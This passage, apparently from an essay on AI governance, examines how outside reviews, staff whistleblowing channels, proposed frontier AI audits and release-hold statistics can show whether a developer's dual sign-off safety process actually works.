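Under its current policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It should reveal whether a report went out without approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but not whether the RSO was wrong to approve one.

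A separate kind of review covers the reasoning in a Risk Report. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its analysis is, and whether Anthropic's redactions to the public version are reasonable. They must be experts on dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also wants to avoid organisations whose income comes entirely from AI companies. Reviewers may publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information.

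These are good rules on conflicts of interest, but the policy rarely requires a review. It does so when Anthropic withholds details that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important from a report on a model capable of automating AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The timing is also a weakness. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have usually approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees a report.

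In one section of the August 2026 report, Claude reviews the assessment of its own misalignment risks. This may catch some errors, but like any AI system's review of itself, it can't replace an outside reviewer.

Outside reviewers also depend on the company's consent. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A developer can have good reasons to decline a particular test, but if it can choose who reviews its models and when, the public will hear least about the releases that most need checking.

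#### Reports from staff

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor arrives. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can notice if a report leaves out something they have seen. The company investigates complaints about possible breaches, documents its findings and updates the board every quarter, including on complaints it could not substantiate.

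Anthropic published its reporting policy in December 2025. The whistleblower organisation AIWI called it partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) because it covered suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy but not every kind of legal violation. In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised version that added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is useful because a junior engineer who isn't sure that a missing test counts as a violation is far more likely to ask a question than to file an accusation.

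#### A proposal for full audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. Independent auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practices in the industry. They would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a safe model can become dangerous through poor security or bad decisions.

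Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit assurance. They recommend the first for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

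The second level would suit dual sign-off well. Auditors could read governance records and interview staff, so they could ask a safety signatory in private whether the written reasons were her real ones. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when they stopped being true. For example, a finding that "both signatories review every new model" would lapse if the company changed who signs.

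The main difficulty is that developers who choose and pay their auditors can pick lenient ones, as the Gujarat factories did. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent this, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not settle on one. Some of the contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models and could gain business from the plan, though they also know how much a developer can hide.

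### What a record without holds proves

A company can approve 20 releases in a row without a hold by chance, though this may look suspicious to an auditor. If each release has a 10% chance of deserving a hold, and the signatories stop every one that does, the chance of no holds in 20 releases is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

| Share of releases that deserve a hold | Chance of no holds in 20 releases | Releases needed before that chance falls below 5% |
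|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |

Suppose a director initially thinks the safety function is equally likely to be diligent or to approve everything. After 20 releases without a hold, the probability that it approves everything rises to about 89% if one release in ten deserves a hold, but only to 60% if one in fifty does. Nobody knows how often releases deserve a hold, and a good process makes it less often. The absence of holds is therefore a reason to look at the records, but it doesn't prove that the safety function approves everything.

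Holds are also hard to count. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. That pause could appear in a log as one hold, as several, or as none if no team had yet asked for approval.

Other signs reveal more about how the process works.

| Sign | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
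|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Releases that went ahead against the safety function's recommendation | The written reason still convinces a reader a year later |
| Late evidence | Test results that arrived after the second signature | The late test only repeated an earlier one |
| Unmet conditions | Promises still open after their deadline | The feature they concerned never launched |
| Changes during review | Releases that the signatories narrowed or sent back for more work | A low count may mean that teams consulted the safety function early |
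| Reading time | Hours between a complete file and the signature | The release was a small update |

Two hypothetical companies each had 20 releases and no holds. At the first, the signatories narrowed or sent back nine releases and signed only after all test results were in, and staff met 48 of 50 conditions on time. At the second, the signatories changed one release, signed six before the final results were in, and left 17 of 50 conditions unmet. A count of holds can't distinguish the two companies, but an auditor with good decision records could tell them apart in a day or two.

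Unmet conditions deserve the most attention. A safety signatory may approve a model on condition that its classifier covers Hindi by 30 June. If the deadline is missed and nobody checks, the company is running a release that one of its two signatories has not approved. The simplest remedy is to make the approval expire. The deployment system can store the date and close Hindi access on 1 July unless the safety signatory has confirmed that the classifier covers Hindi.
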